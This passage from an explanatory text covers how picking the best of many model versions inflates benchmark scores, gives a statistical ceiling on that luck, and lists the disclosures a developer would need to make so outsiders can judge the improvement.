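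The range depends on how much the outsider knows about the versions. If all the versions answered the same questions, and their individual errors had the smaller variance of 1.5 from the reliability example, luck would range from 0.4 to 1.3 points. If the outsider doesn't know how much the true scores differed, luck could be anywhere from almost zero, if one version was far ahead, to 4.2 points, if 30 versions were equally good.

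The outsider can still set a ceiling. If the errors are normally distributed, the average luck in the best of K scores is never more than:

maximum average luck = standard deviation of the error × sqrt(2 × ln K)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The limit holds even when the errors are related or the true scores differ. It rises slowly with the number of versions, reaching only 7.6 points for 1,000 versions on this 500-question test.

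The ceiling doesn't apply if the developer used the selection questions to train the versions or to decide what to try next. An agent that rewrites itself does this continually. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that for such an agent, the usual guarantees for learning from limited data depend on every predictor its rules could have led it to, including those it never built. The guarantees hold only if the complexity of that whole set is limited. The paper proposes accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate data by a set margin and keeps the system below a complexity limit. Someone assessing such an agent therefore needs to know its rules for making and accepting changes, as well as how many versions it tested.

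An outsider with access to both models can test them on fresh questions. This removes the luck, but it leaves the rest of the problem in place. If the new model turns out to be 2 points better, the developer may have improved the old model by 2 points, or made eight versions that were no better on average and picked a good one. To narrow this down, the developer would have to publish:

- the number of versions it tested, including those it abandoned or withdrew, and the version it would have kept without testing
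- the parent or parents of each version, and the data, computation and seed used to train it
- every version's result on every question, so that others can estimate the reliability and the errors that the versions share
- the rule for choosing the winner, including any reasons other than the score, and a record of which questions influenced training or earlier choices
- the harness, settings, limits on answer length and number of runs for each score
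- fresh test results for the winner, its parent and an unchanged copy, and for some randomly chosen versions before and after the same training
- the dates of the training data, the checks for leaked questions and any known faults in the grading

The developer could replace version names and question text with code numbers, so most of this information wouldn't reveal how its models work. A harder problem is that outsiders can't tell whether the list of versions is complete. Even an independent organisation that runs the tests can count only the versions submitted to it, not those the developer tested privately and never submitted.
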